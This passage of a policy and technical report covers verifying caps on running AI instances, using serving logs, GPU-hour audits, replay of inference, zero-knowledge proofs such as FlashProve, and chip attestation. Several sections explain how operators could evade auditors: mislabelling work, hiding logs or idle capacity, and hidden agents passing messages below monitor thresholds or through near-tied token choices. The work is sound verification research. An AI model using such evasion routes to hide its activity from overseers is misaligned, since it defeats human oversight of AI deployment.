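A rule based on recent activity would also require the log to include the time of each call to the model. Serving software already has these times because it has to decide which request runs next. The operator could have the software report the number of active contexts once a minute, or 1,440 numbers a day for each data center, and keep the millions of underlying records for the auditor to sample.

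Checking a cap on the peak number of instances requires the minute-by-minute figures, because an average for each two-week disclosure period would not show the peak. An operator could run three million instances on one day and about 850,000 on each of the other thirteen, and still average one million.

Auditors can check these figures against GPU-hours. If 800 instances share a 72-chip rack equally for an hour, each accounts for 0.09 GPU-hours. If 2,400 share it, each accounts for 0.03. Accurate entries would therefore show whether an operator with 1,250 racks was running one million instances or three million, even though the racks would look the same to an inspector. This requires the company to divide GPU-hours among the contexts in a batch by a fixed rule and to record partly empty batches. A rack serving three people still counts as in use and consumes the same 72 GPU-hours every hour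 as a full one.

Auditors can count contexts using only times, models and numbers of tokens. The records' original purpose, deciding whether a job is capabilities research, can require more private information because someone may have to read what the model wrote. Zero-data-retention contracts make that impossible for some customers.

### Trial runs for training

Some running instances exist only to train the next model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt (called a rollout), and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. During a rollout, the model reads a prompt, writes tokens and perhaps uses tools, as it would for a customer, so a coding agent practicing on an old bug puts the same kind of load on the chips as one fixing a customer's bug.

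Dean and Larsen class rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. In their log, a rollout is identified by its internal user and a note that its output feeds into training, both of which the company writes.

A rollout is an instance under the definition used here, since it has its own context and token stream. Whether a cap should include rollouts depends on the reason for the cap. If the worry is that large groups of agents can do things that small groups can't, or that AIs may have moral status, a rollout matters as much as any other instance. A government worried about jobs could reasonably leave rollouts out, because they do no work for anyone and their number would jump whenever a training run began.

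An exemption would be hard to police, though. If half of the capabilities R&D in the earlier example of an operator with 5,000 racks consists of rollouts and internal agents, that is 1.28 million instances at 800 per rack, compared with 840,000 serving customers. If rollouts were exempt, the count would depend heavily on how the company labeled the larger group. It would be safer to count rollouts and report them on a separate line, so that negotiators could set a different limit for them.

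This is compatible with how others account for training. The first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is to count all the compute a project uses. A rollout's compute would go into the training run's total, and its context would go into the count of instances. The two totals measure different things, so nothing is counted twice.

Work that looks like serving customers can also feed training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, considers a rule that would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers. An outside firm could then buy access to the company's model, use it to produce training data or rollouts, and sell the graded results back to the company. To prevent this, the post suggests that companies agree not to buy outside AI-generated data or train on customers' data. An instance cap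 wouldn't need either promise, because an instance counts toward the cap whether its output goes to a customer or to a training run.

Verifying a cap on instances requires much less classification than verifying a cap on capabilities research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows more than they do and most projects will mix the two. It would prefer that companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so that competitors also get any capability gains. A verifier counting instances only has to determine whether a model was producing tokens and for how many contexts.

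### What auditors can check

Lifland divides the audit into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see was used as claimed, and that no other compute is in use. Most of the first task is reconciliation, much like an ordinary financial audit. The second involves searching for facilities that don't appear in any record.

A 72-chip rack has 1,728 GPU-hours in a day. The GPU-hours logged for that rack, plus its idle GPU-hours, should add up to the same total. If they add up to 1,600, 128 GPU-hours are unaccounted for, about 7% of the total. The auditor can also compare the tokens in the log with the tokens on customers' bills. To count instances, the auditor could have the serving software list its active contexts at an unannounced moment, and later check that the log shows the same number for that moment. It might also re-run a sample of the logged work to see whether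 the output matches.

Sampling works well for detecting large misstatements. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction f of that compute belongs in another category, the chance that at least one of the 30 draws lands on it is 1 − (1 − f)^30. That is 96% when f is 10% and 45% when f is 2%. The formula doesn't account for the chance that a reader fails to recognize a misclassified project from its description.

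Auditors also need good access. The AI Futures Project recommends that they work inside the company, much as privileged employees do. It adds that interviews with legally protected whistleblowers might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. Far more people can take part in whistleblowing than in a formal audit, since any engineer who sees racks running unlogged work can report it.

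Penalties depend on where the company publishes. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then move to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board will want to avoid signing something false. They also say liability would not stop executives who lie anyway, staff who deceive their own leadership, or companies that satisfy the wording of the measure while defeating its purpose.

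Auditors have interests of their own. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers of American AI deployed abroad. The consultancy acknowledges an interest in the outcome, because it helped build the compliance system behind a framework for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The paper leaves open how to accredit overseers, control their conflicts of interest, keep a few firms from dominating the business, and decide who is liable for a bad audit. A system for counting instances would have to settle the same questions, and the stakes would probably be higher, because few firms understand AI serving software well enough to audit it and many of those would like the operators as clients.

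### Why the basic version is not enough

Dean and Larsen themselves conclude that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They list seven kinds of attack, and their diagram places five of them at the stage where logging software records the chips' work in the database. An auditor can find contradictions by comparing different parts of the company's records, but this won't reveal anything the company has consistently left out.

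The loopholes fall into three broad kinds, and they affect a count of instances differently from a cap on research.

*Misclassified work* is among the attacks that most worry the two authors, partly because a company can do it without lying outright. It does less damage to an instance count, which needs fewer categories. The remaining danger is that a company records inference as some other kind of computation, such as the part of training that adjusts the weights.

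*Work run elsewhere* is their other main worry. A company might have a partner do the work, or buy it from a rival as a service. Lifland points out that a company barred from using its own newest model for research could use another company's. Under an instance cap, those instances would appear in the other company's log, so the world total would still be right. But each company's count would include the instances it ran, not necessarily those it benefited from.

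*Missing logs* hurt an instance count most. Reconciling the hours exposes them only if the company can't pass off the missing hours as idle. In the example disclosure, 7% of the compute is idle. For the operator with 5,000 racks, that is 350 racks, enough to run 280,000 instances at the usual density. Auditors therefore need evidence of idle time from outside the log, such as power readings.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is best treated as a design target, because no company has yet put the system into operation and nobody has tested it by having one team hide work and another look for it. In the blog version of their proposal, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident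 in any given detail.

The 6% figure also refers to shares of compute. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, an error that large would be serious even for the original purpose. Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap on capabilities research, and a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

The error could be much larger in a count of instances. Suppose an operator has declared one million instances on 1,250 racks and can misreport 6% of its compute, or 75 racks. The number of instances those racks could run depends on the density.

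| Instances per rack | Extra instances on 75 racks | Error in a declared count of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 800, the declared density | 60,000 | 6% |
| 2,900, the density implied by SemiAnalysis' tests at about 35 tokens per second | 217,500 | 22% |
| 11,400, the modeled density at the same speed | 855,000 | 86% |

This also assumes that the other 1,175 racks run exactly what the operator logged. If the operator ran more contexts on them than it declared, the auditor couldn't detect this even from a perfect account of compute shares, because the shares wouldn't change. The 6% figure applies to instances only if the auditor also checks how many contexts shared each rack.

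Both readings also depend on a complete list of chips. If an operator keeps a tenth of its chips in a building the auditor doesn't know about, it has already exceeded the 6%, however well the audit covers the rest.

Trials could replace the projection with a measurement. IFP recommends that CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, set up a consortium with industry to prototype verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. Testers there could run a known number of instances, falsify the records in various ways, and see how far off the auditors' count was.

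### Rented chips and foreign hosts

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator owns its racks, but some of the leading developers rent most of the compute they use, often in other countries. A company in one country may run its model on chips that belong to a cloud provider in a second country, for customers in a third. All three governments might count the same instances, or none might, because each expects the others to do it.

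The owner of the chips (the host) and the company renting them (the tenant) have different information. The host knows the number and type of chips, where they are, how many hours it supplied and whose name is on the contract. If it rents out whole machines, it may not be able to see which model is running or for how many users. The tenant has records of its models, tokens and contexts. It makes sense for the tenant to declare the instances and for the host to declare the chips it rented to that tenant. Auditors can then use the host's declaration to check the tenant's, without adding it to the total number of instances.

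The host's record and the tenant's log have to agree. Suppose a host supplies 500 racks to a foreign tenant for a 30-day month, which is 360,000 rack-hours. The tenant's log accounts for 302,400, including idle time. The missing 57,600 rack-hours equal 80 racks running all month, enough for 64,000 instances at 800 per rack. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as the host billing for racks that were down for repair or the tenant renting some of them to a third company. To find out, an auditor would need both parties to identify each rental by the same contract number, chip type, site, and start and end times.

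Double counting is simpler to prevent, because the agreement has to choose one basis for counting. If the tenant's country counts by operator and the host's country counts by location, the 400,000 instances on those 500 racks become 800,000 in the world total. Counting by operator suits a cap on what each company or state may run, but counting by location is easier to inspect because inspectors need only one government's permission. An agreement could set its limits by operator and still require every host country to report chips by location, so that others could compare the two.

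Several common arrangements need a rule of their own:

- A cloud provider may run a developer's model as a service under its own name. The provider controls the serving software and should declare the instances, with the developer named as the source of the model.
- A company may build an agent on another company's model without having any chips. Its instances are already in the model provider's log, so it should declare none.
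- A reseller may rent chips from a large cloud and pass them on in smaller pieces. Each company in the chain has to declare what it received and what it passed on, or the trail ends at the reseller.

All of this depends on the host's cooperation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers can act as intermediaries for regulators and should have legal obligations relating to the AI that customers develop and deploy on their machines. For counting instances, the most valuable obligation would be to keep rental records and show them to an auditor.

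American rules on cloud customers have developed with other aims. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreign transactions that could train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. More than a year later, the department had not made the proposal final. In May 2025 it issued guidance warning providers that they may need an export license before letting companies based in China and certain other countries train AI models on advanced chips, if the provider knows that the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to extend export controls, written for physical shipments, to the remote use of controlled chips.

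Identity checks of this kind would help a verifier a good deal, because matching the records of a host and a tenant requires knowing who the tenant is. The reporting and licensing triggers would help much less, since the 2024 proposal and the 2025 guidance both concern training. A foreign tenant that rented 500 racks to run 400,000 instances of a trained model would not set off either. A cap on instances would need a new trigger based on the amount of inference or on the number of chips rented for any purpose.

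Audits are harder between rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. An auditor that satisfies the United States may not satisfy China, particularly if the audit firm is American and the detailed logs never leave the United States. The two sides could agree on a joint team, or each could appoint its own auditors for the other's companies. Either way, foreign inspectors would see records of which customers use which models and how heavily. Governments that use commercial AI for defense work would probably want the entries for that work withheld, which could make the other side suspicious.

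### Estimates from outside

Anyone can compare a declaration with public information. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer gives rough compute totals for five leading developers, independent of their usage logs. If an operator declared 200,000 H100-equivalents when outsiders had estimated 480,000, an auditor would have good reason to ask where the rest were. Because the estimates include rented compute, they could also help an auditor notice a foreign host missing from the declaration.

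They aren't fully independent, because the power figures and financial filings behind them often come from the companies themselves or their suppliers. A company determined to hide a large rental would try to keep it out of these figures and filings too. But it would have to mislead its investors, and the host would still record the revenue.

The estimates are also much more informative about chips than about use. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily tokens from its chips in October 2025, the highest figure was ten times the lowest. If OpenAI had declared 20 trillion tokens a day but produced 60 trillion, both numbers would have been within that range. Only the usage figures, which rest largely on what the company and its customers disclose, would have counted against the higher number.

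## Checking declared inference by re-running it or proving it

Outside estimates were too imprecise to distinguish 20 trillion tokens a day from 60 trillion. To find out which figure is right, a verifier has to check the work itself, either by replay or by cryptographic proof. In replay, a trusted machine reruns a sample of the declared work, and the verifier checks whether the output matches. A cryptographic proof is a file that the operator can produce only if the declared model wrote the declared reply.

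Both methods work because running a model is a calculation. The same weights, prompt and random choices should give the same tokens, no matter who runs the model. If an operator declares that a small model generated a reply that came from a large one, the verifier will get a different reply when it runs the small model.

### One request from start to finish

The most detailed design for replay comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya designed it for two rival states that don't trust each other's chips, and published it as a draft for experts to criticize. A single chatbot request would go through these steps:

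1. *Recording.* The chips that serve the request belong to a unit of perhaps a few hundred accelerators. Everything entering or leaving the unit passes a network tap, a simple device that copies traffic. The tap sees the prompt and reply mixed in with file transfers, engineers' logins and other users' requests.
2. *Fingerprinting.* The tap converts each group of data packets into a hash, a short code that changes completely if one bit of the data changes. Only the hashes go to the verifier. Nobody can read the traffic from them, but they stop the operator from substituting different data later.
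3. *Declaring.* The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.
4. *Challenging.* At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into a sealed-off group of computers inside the data center, along with the settings it used.
5. *Re-running.* At least three computers check the data separately: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each confirms that the data fits the hashes and then runs the model again.
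6. *Reporting.* If the three agree, they release a result that both sides can see. Normally it lists only the hashes that passed.

Most of the complexity comes from the need to keep the traffic secret. The traffic contains customers' conversations and business secrets, and some of the devices handling it belong to a rival state. The operator therefore recomputes the tap's hashes to make sure the tap is sending nothing else. The operator also passes the signal through its own gateway, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light.

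The verifier can re-run the inference on an ordinary AI accelerator without having to trust such a complicated chip. A small trusted device can give the accelerator the prompt and settings, withhold the declared output, and then compare that output with the accelerator's. Even a sabotaged accelerator can't fake a match, because it never receives the declared output.

If the operator can't produce data that fits a hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different output, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three computers' outputs differ, they release nothing and the parties investigate. Cankaya worries about this stage because an agreement would soon collapse if every bug counted as a violation, while a cheater could pass off violations as malfunctions if none did. The paper leaves the procedure for telling malfunctions from violations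 to the negotiators.

### How Plan A differs

Plan A, the scheme in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has a narrower aim than Cankaya's. Cankaya wants evidence detailed enough to identify every forward pass (one run of the model over a batch), so that inspectors could later check almost any rule. Plan A mainly has to show that chips are running approved models and not training new ones. The verifier would hold a list of approved weights and inference programs, and replay would confirm that the traffic came from them.

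In Plan A, only the verifier needs to trust the replay machine. This makes the machine simpler to build, but it handles the operator's weights, code and conversations, and might leak them. If its hidden output stayed below one kilobit per second, stealing the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 250 years. But a training method or a customer's secret could fit in a few kilobytes and leak in under a minute. Plan A expects developers to be fairly open about their methods anyway, so it can accept more of this risk than an agreement between hostile states could.

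Plan A also relies more on physical limits. Racks in a data center normally share a very fast backend network, which training uses heavily, and a slower frontend network for prompts, replies and files. Plan A would remove the backend network and limit traffic on the frontend network. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full trillion-byte update to the weights, so ordinary training would almost stop. The limit would hardly restrict how many instances a rack could run, because a rack producing 400,000 tokens per second sends only about 1.6 megabytes of text per second, whether it is running 870 instances or 11,400.

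The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing the components that both schemes need. Among other things, it is testing whether glass splitters, which copy traffic by dividing the light in a fiber, still work at the speeds of the newest data center links without disturbing them. The result affects how cheaply inspectors could monitor the fast internal networks as well as the frontend.

### How many checks are enough

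Replay uses the same formula as an auditor sampling projects, with f now the false share of the declared work and n the number of random checks:

chance of catching at least one false piece = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of declared outputs are false, a verifier that checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false output, because the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Cankaya gives the results for other sample sizes.

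| Checks | Chance of catching 1% false | Chance of catching 0.1% false | If all pass, false share is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of those requests were falsely declared, re-running 3,000 a day, or about one in 5.7 million, would catch at least one false declaration on 95% of days. A verifier that re-ran 300 a day would have the same chance of catching one over ten days if the cheating continued.

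This is why Cankaya thinks a verifier can deter a state without watching everything. A state that signs an agreement and cheats wants to hide its cheating, so the harm from being caught even once could far outweigh the benefit of running a few extra instances.

The formula holds only if every check of a false output detects it and the verifier samples with the right probabilities. If the verifier draws every request with equal probability, a ten-word question is as likely to be checked as an agent's 100,000-token session. An operator could then put its false declarations into a few very long sessions, which might make up 1% of requests but contain half of all the tokens. Drawing requests in proportion to their tokens would remove that advantage.

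An error of 1% would be excellent for a count. At most 10,000 of a million declared instances would be false, an error far smaller than the fourfold gap between the modeled and measured number of instances on one rack. But the 1% applies only to work that the operator declared.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Replay is hard in practice because language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate. The software normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, and an operator can record those choices. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that outputs still vary when the software always takes the most probable token, even with an open-source serving program running on one's own hardware.

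Rounding is a large part of why re-running the same inference can produce different tokens. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but add up billions of numbers, and the order can depend on how many other instances are in the batch. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every token after that may differ too.

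A verifier can tolerate these differences. Cankaya cites a method called DiFR, which gives the model the whole declared reply at once as input and tests statistically whether the model would have written it. This is faster than generating the reply again, because chips process input tokens in parallel. DiFR can also detect that an operator used a copy of the model with more heavily rounded weights. However, any tolerance leaves room for a dishonest operator, who could hide a message in the reply by choosing between tokens that are almost equally likely. Cankaya also cites statistical work that tightened the limit on such messages by orders of magnitude.

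The other approach is to remove the differences. An operator can use software that does its arithmetic in a fixed order regardless of the batch. A system called Verde does this across several kinds of Nvidia GPU, using higher-precision numbers. Cankaya prefers to let the operator's software run as it likes and to record what the verifier needs in order to repeat it:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format the operator used
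- how the operator divided the model among chips, for reading and for writing
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes while the system is running, and it can be recorded as a single whole number. With this information, a different kind of chip can emulate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, using an emulator not yet optimized for speed.

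*Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) gives a reason to test Cankaya's list before relying on it. Ronan studied Qwen3 models running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the vLLM serving software, and traced variation in the results to request order, the compile cache (stored versions of the programs that run on the chip), the device and the server's state. Some of these overlap with Cankaya's list. For example, request order affects which requests share a batch. The server's state is harder to write down in advance, and an honest operator that left out something relevant would fail the checks.

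People disagree about how much these checks would slow an operator down. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines both use deterministic software for training runs in production. DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal, and Thinking Machines puts it at 5%. For an operator with 1,250 racks, 5% is the work of about 60 racks. Cankaya argues that recording the batch size avoids even that loss, since the chips do exactly what they would have done anyway. Others, including people working on Plan A, consider the question open because OpenAI and Anthropic tune their serving systems heavily and might lose more speed. The low figures come from two developers' own training software, so they don't show how much speed a different company would lose when serving customers.

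### Work that nobody declared

Replay confirms that declared work happened as declared, but it does not by itself rule out extra work on the same chips. For example, an operator could truthfully declare that a rack runs 800 instances, each writing 35 tokens per second, and every sample would match. Those instances produce only 28,000 tokens per second in total, while SemiAnalysis measured about 101,000 from this type of rack when the instances ran slowly. The remaining capacity could run about 2,000 more instances.

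Network taps help because they record all traffic across the boundary, declared or not. In Cankaya's design, the operator must be able to explain nearly all the data leaving a unit using the data that entered it and the computation its chips ran. An undeclared chatbot with thousands of customers would leave a lot of text unexplained.

Hidden agents are harder to catch than hidden customers or hidden training. Agents in one unit can exchange messages that never cross a tap, and after a week's work they may need to send out only a short answer. Cankaya thinks hidden communication can realistically be held below kilobits per second but not eliminated. One kilobit per second is about 30 tokens of plain text per second, or 2.7 million tokens a day. That is far too slow to move a large model's weights, but it would be ample for sending the conclusions of several thousand agents. A leak small enough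 to be acceptable under a limit on training might therefore be too large under a limit on instances.

The verifier also has to account for the chips' remaining time, which Cankaya calls resource accounting. A simulation calculates how long the declared work should have occupied the processors and memory, and the verifier compares the result with what the hardware could have done. For the rack above, this would show that the declared instances used little more than a quarter of the possible output. The operator would then have to show that the rest was idle. Electrical measurements could provide independent evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests one such method. Cankaya mentions research on resource accounting but says the results are unpublished.

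The verifier has to account for memory in a similar way. On a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, 800 contexts of 8,000 tokens each would leave room for about 45,000 more contexts. To check that this space is unused, the verifier can fill it with random numbers that can't be compressed and then request a few of them from unpredictable positions. A machine that had kept something else there would have to fetch the missing numbers from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading from ordinary server memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, from another server's memory one or two microseconds, and from a very fast solid-state drive several microseconds. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing.

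Filling the memory also takes time, and the chips can't serve users until it is done. Cankaya estimates that filling a whole unit's memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives would take hours. In Amodo's first test, a provable wipe of one rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the drives out of the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

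Wiping memory is much more useful against training than against hidden instances. Training builds up changes to the weights over days or weeks, and a wipe destroys any that have not left the rack. After a wipe, a hidden agent can restart from the text of its work so far, and 100,000 tokens of text take up only about 400 kilobytes. To count instances, the verifier would do better to keep unused memory filled with random numbers while the declared instances run. However, operators would then lose the spare memory they use for sudden demand and for the contexts of waiting agents.

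### Proving which model wrote a reply

Replay needs a machine that sees the operator's secrets, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is roughly "the model with this fingerprint, given this prompt, produced this reply", and the weights stay secret.

For years these proofs were far too slow. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than plain inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that sharply reduced this overhead. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and named checking compliance with AI pacing rules as one possible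 use.

FlashProve works in two stages. The provider first computes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights, and publishes it. After the model has answered some requests, a GPU goes back over them and produces a proof for each. The checker needs only the commitment, the request, the reply and the proof. The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. These are the results in Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*:

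| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving, 24 requests at a time | 111 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Proving one request alone | 17 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with plain inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

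FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second, so each token takes 9 milliseconds of an H100's time. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, proving a million tokens costs about $5. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about 9 seconds, although the hardware may have differed.

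Proving every request would still be impractical, since each serving GPU would need at least 72 others to prove its work. Sampling makes the workload manageable. One H100 running all day could prove about 9,400 requests of 1,024 tokens. If every proof passed, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.03% of the eligible requests were false, however large the fleet. Cankaya had earlier estimated that a similar daily audit would need about 100 GPUs, using an older system, zkLLM, and a smaller model.

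Those 9,400 requests would all be short, because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. The coding agents in Artificial Analysis' test had inputs averaging 27,000 tokens, so the sample would omit the instances that matter most to anyone worried about large groups of agents. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a rival system launched in August 2026, has reached a window of about 16,000 tokens in early tests on one H100, which is still too short for most long coding sessions. Even if FlashProve's proving time grew only in proportion to length, an H100 would need about 19 minutes to prove one 128,000-token context. The operator might avoid some of this work by publishing hashes of the stored context and proving a single step of the reply, but that would need its own design and testing.

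Rounding is a problem here too. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips mostly use rounded fractions. Unless the proof reproduces the chip's rounding exactly, it may lead to a different token from the one the customer received. Cankaya describes reproducing this rounding inside a proof as an open and intricate problem.

Errors in the proof system would be worse, because they could let an operator prove something false, as has happened with other zero-knowledge systems. Anthropic's team used Claude to help build FlashProve and wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees in the language Lean. It also wrote two programs for checking proofs, a fast one and a slow reference version, which agreed on every test. But Pogorelec explains that the team does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.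 The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

Even a slightly altered model needs a new commitment. An operator with a thousand customized versions would spend about 650 hours of machine time preparing the commitments, which is feasible.

FlashProve can't show when the reply was written, which chip wrote it, or how many other replies that chip was writing at the time. The operator can produce the proof later on a different machine. To learn when and where the reply was written, the verifier would have to combine the proofs with network taps, whose hashes both sides timestamp as they arrive. The proofs still wouldn't cover the operator's undeclared work, and the verifier would need other evidence to notice it.

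### Should inference come first?

*AI 2040* proposes building checks for inference first and checks for training later. The main argument is that inference checks would make a pause in training cost much less if governments agreed to one soon. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools aren't ready to deploy, so governments would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. A data center could reopen if checks showed it was only running existing models.

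Inference is also easier to check than training. A reply depends on fixed weights and a small amount of text, so a verifier can re-run one reply without re-running others. A training step depends on weights that keep changing, and repeating one can require terabytes of data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that one strong measure would probably be enough to make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its examples include wiping memory every few minutes and re-running enough output to hold hidden communication below 0.01% of capacity. It guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around such measures, and governments could use that year to build better ones. But the guess excludes rapid research by AI systems, which may be the reason an agreement is needed.

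Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, objects to putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. Lui wants to keep training verification available as an alternative, but does not call inference checks useless or ask researchers to abandon them. Training verification would check that permitted training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. It is arguably harder technically, but it would allow an agreement under which some training continued. If researchers had built only inference checks, negotiators could verify a complete pause and little else.

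Nearly all of the inference-first program's tools apply directly to counting instances, because an instance is by definition running inference. But the program mainly checks whether the chips did anything other than approved inference, so a data center could pass while running three times as many approved instances as it declared.

Lui's position also matters for counting instances. If an agreement allows some training, that training will probably include rollouts, which are instances too. A verifier who could check only customers' requests would miss all the rollouts, and an operator could describe extra agents as part of a permitted training run. Counting instances in a data center that also trains models therefore requires some ability to check training.

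### From verified tokens to instances

Replay and proofs give the verifier a total number of tokens for each model and a limit on how much of that total could be false. With the taps, the verifier also knows roughly when the traffic crossed the boundary. As with the usage log, the verifier still has to infer the number of instances from that total. If a rack has produced 2.4 billion verified tokens in a day, that could be 800 instances running at 35 tokens per second or 280 running at 100, and only a record of when each context was active would let the verifier tell which.

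Cankaya's method of exact replay could supply part of that record, although Cankaya did not design it for counting. The verifier needs the batch size to reproduce the rounding, and during writing the batch size is the number of contexts the chips are adding tokens to at that moment. If an operator declared a batch of 800 when the real one was 2,400, the re-run would often round differently and fail to match. Some batch sizes lead to the same order of arithmetic, so a match may only narrow the range of possible sizes. Recording whole batches, which Cankaya suggests as an alternative, would give the verifier more information because each recorded batch lists all its contexts.

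A verifier could then estimate the number of instances across the fleet by choosing a random second and replaying the batch that each of 100 randomly chosen racks was processing. If the batches averaged 800 contexts and typically varied by about 200 from rack to rack, the estimate for 1,250 racks would be one million instances, give or take about 50,000. Agents waiting for a tool or a person would not appear in these batches, so the verifier would also need the times of their last calls if the rule counted them.

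This evidence would disappear if the operator used software whose arithmetic stays the same regardless of the batch. Such software makes replay easier and may be the better choice for a ban on training. But a re-run would match equally well whether the instance had shared the chips with 800 others or 2,400, so an agreement that limits instances should require operators to record whole batches.

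## Hardware that reports its own use

An operator that has to record whole batches will make those records with its own serving software, which it can rewrite. A verifier could trust the records more if the accelerator made them and signed them in a way the operator couldn't forge. Chips can already do this for some facts about themselves, but not for the number of instances they are running.

A chip could report four different things, and they are at very different stages of development.

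| What the chip reports | Status in late 2026 | Use in counting instances |
|---|---|---|
| Its identity | In products | Shows that a registered chip is genuine and switched on |
| Its location | In products, roughly to the level of a country; harder-to-fool versions are prototypes or proposals | Shows whose total the chip belongs to |
| Its software and model | Products vouch for the low-level software; vouching for the model takes extra software and unsolved research | Shows how much work each instance needs |
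| A running total of its work | Products give owners usage figures; totals that an owner can't falsify are a proposal | Limits how many instances could have run |

### How a chip signs a report

A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation. Producing and checking one takes five steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a secret key in the chip. It also certifies a matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not produce them.
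2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The verifier sends the chip a long random number, the challenge.
4. The chip combines the challenge and the measurements in a report and signs it with the secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, looks for its own random number in the report, and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.

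The random number stops an operator from handing over a report that the chip signed last month, when it was running different software.

Nvidia offers a Remote Attestation Service as part of Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring system for data centers. Nvidia says the service compares a GPU's measurements with Reference Integrity Manifests, which are files listing the correct values.

A valid report describes the chip only at the moment of signing, and the operator could load something else an hour later. The verifier therefore has to send challenges at unpredictable times. If a chip spends 5% of its time running unapproved software, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 randomly timed challenges will arrive during that time. The chip would then report the wrong measurements or fail to answer. Since faulty chips also fail to answer, an agreement would have to set a limit on missed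 answers.

### What confidential computing can show

Attestation is most useful together with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Nvidia sells this feature on its GPUs under the name Confidential Computing. A hospital that wants to process patient records on rented chips could check an attestation first, then send the records encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.

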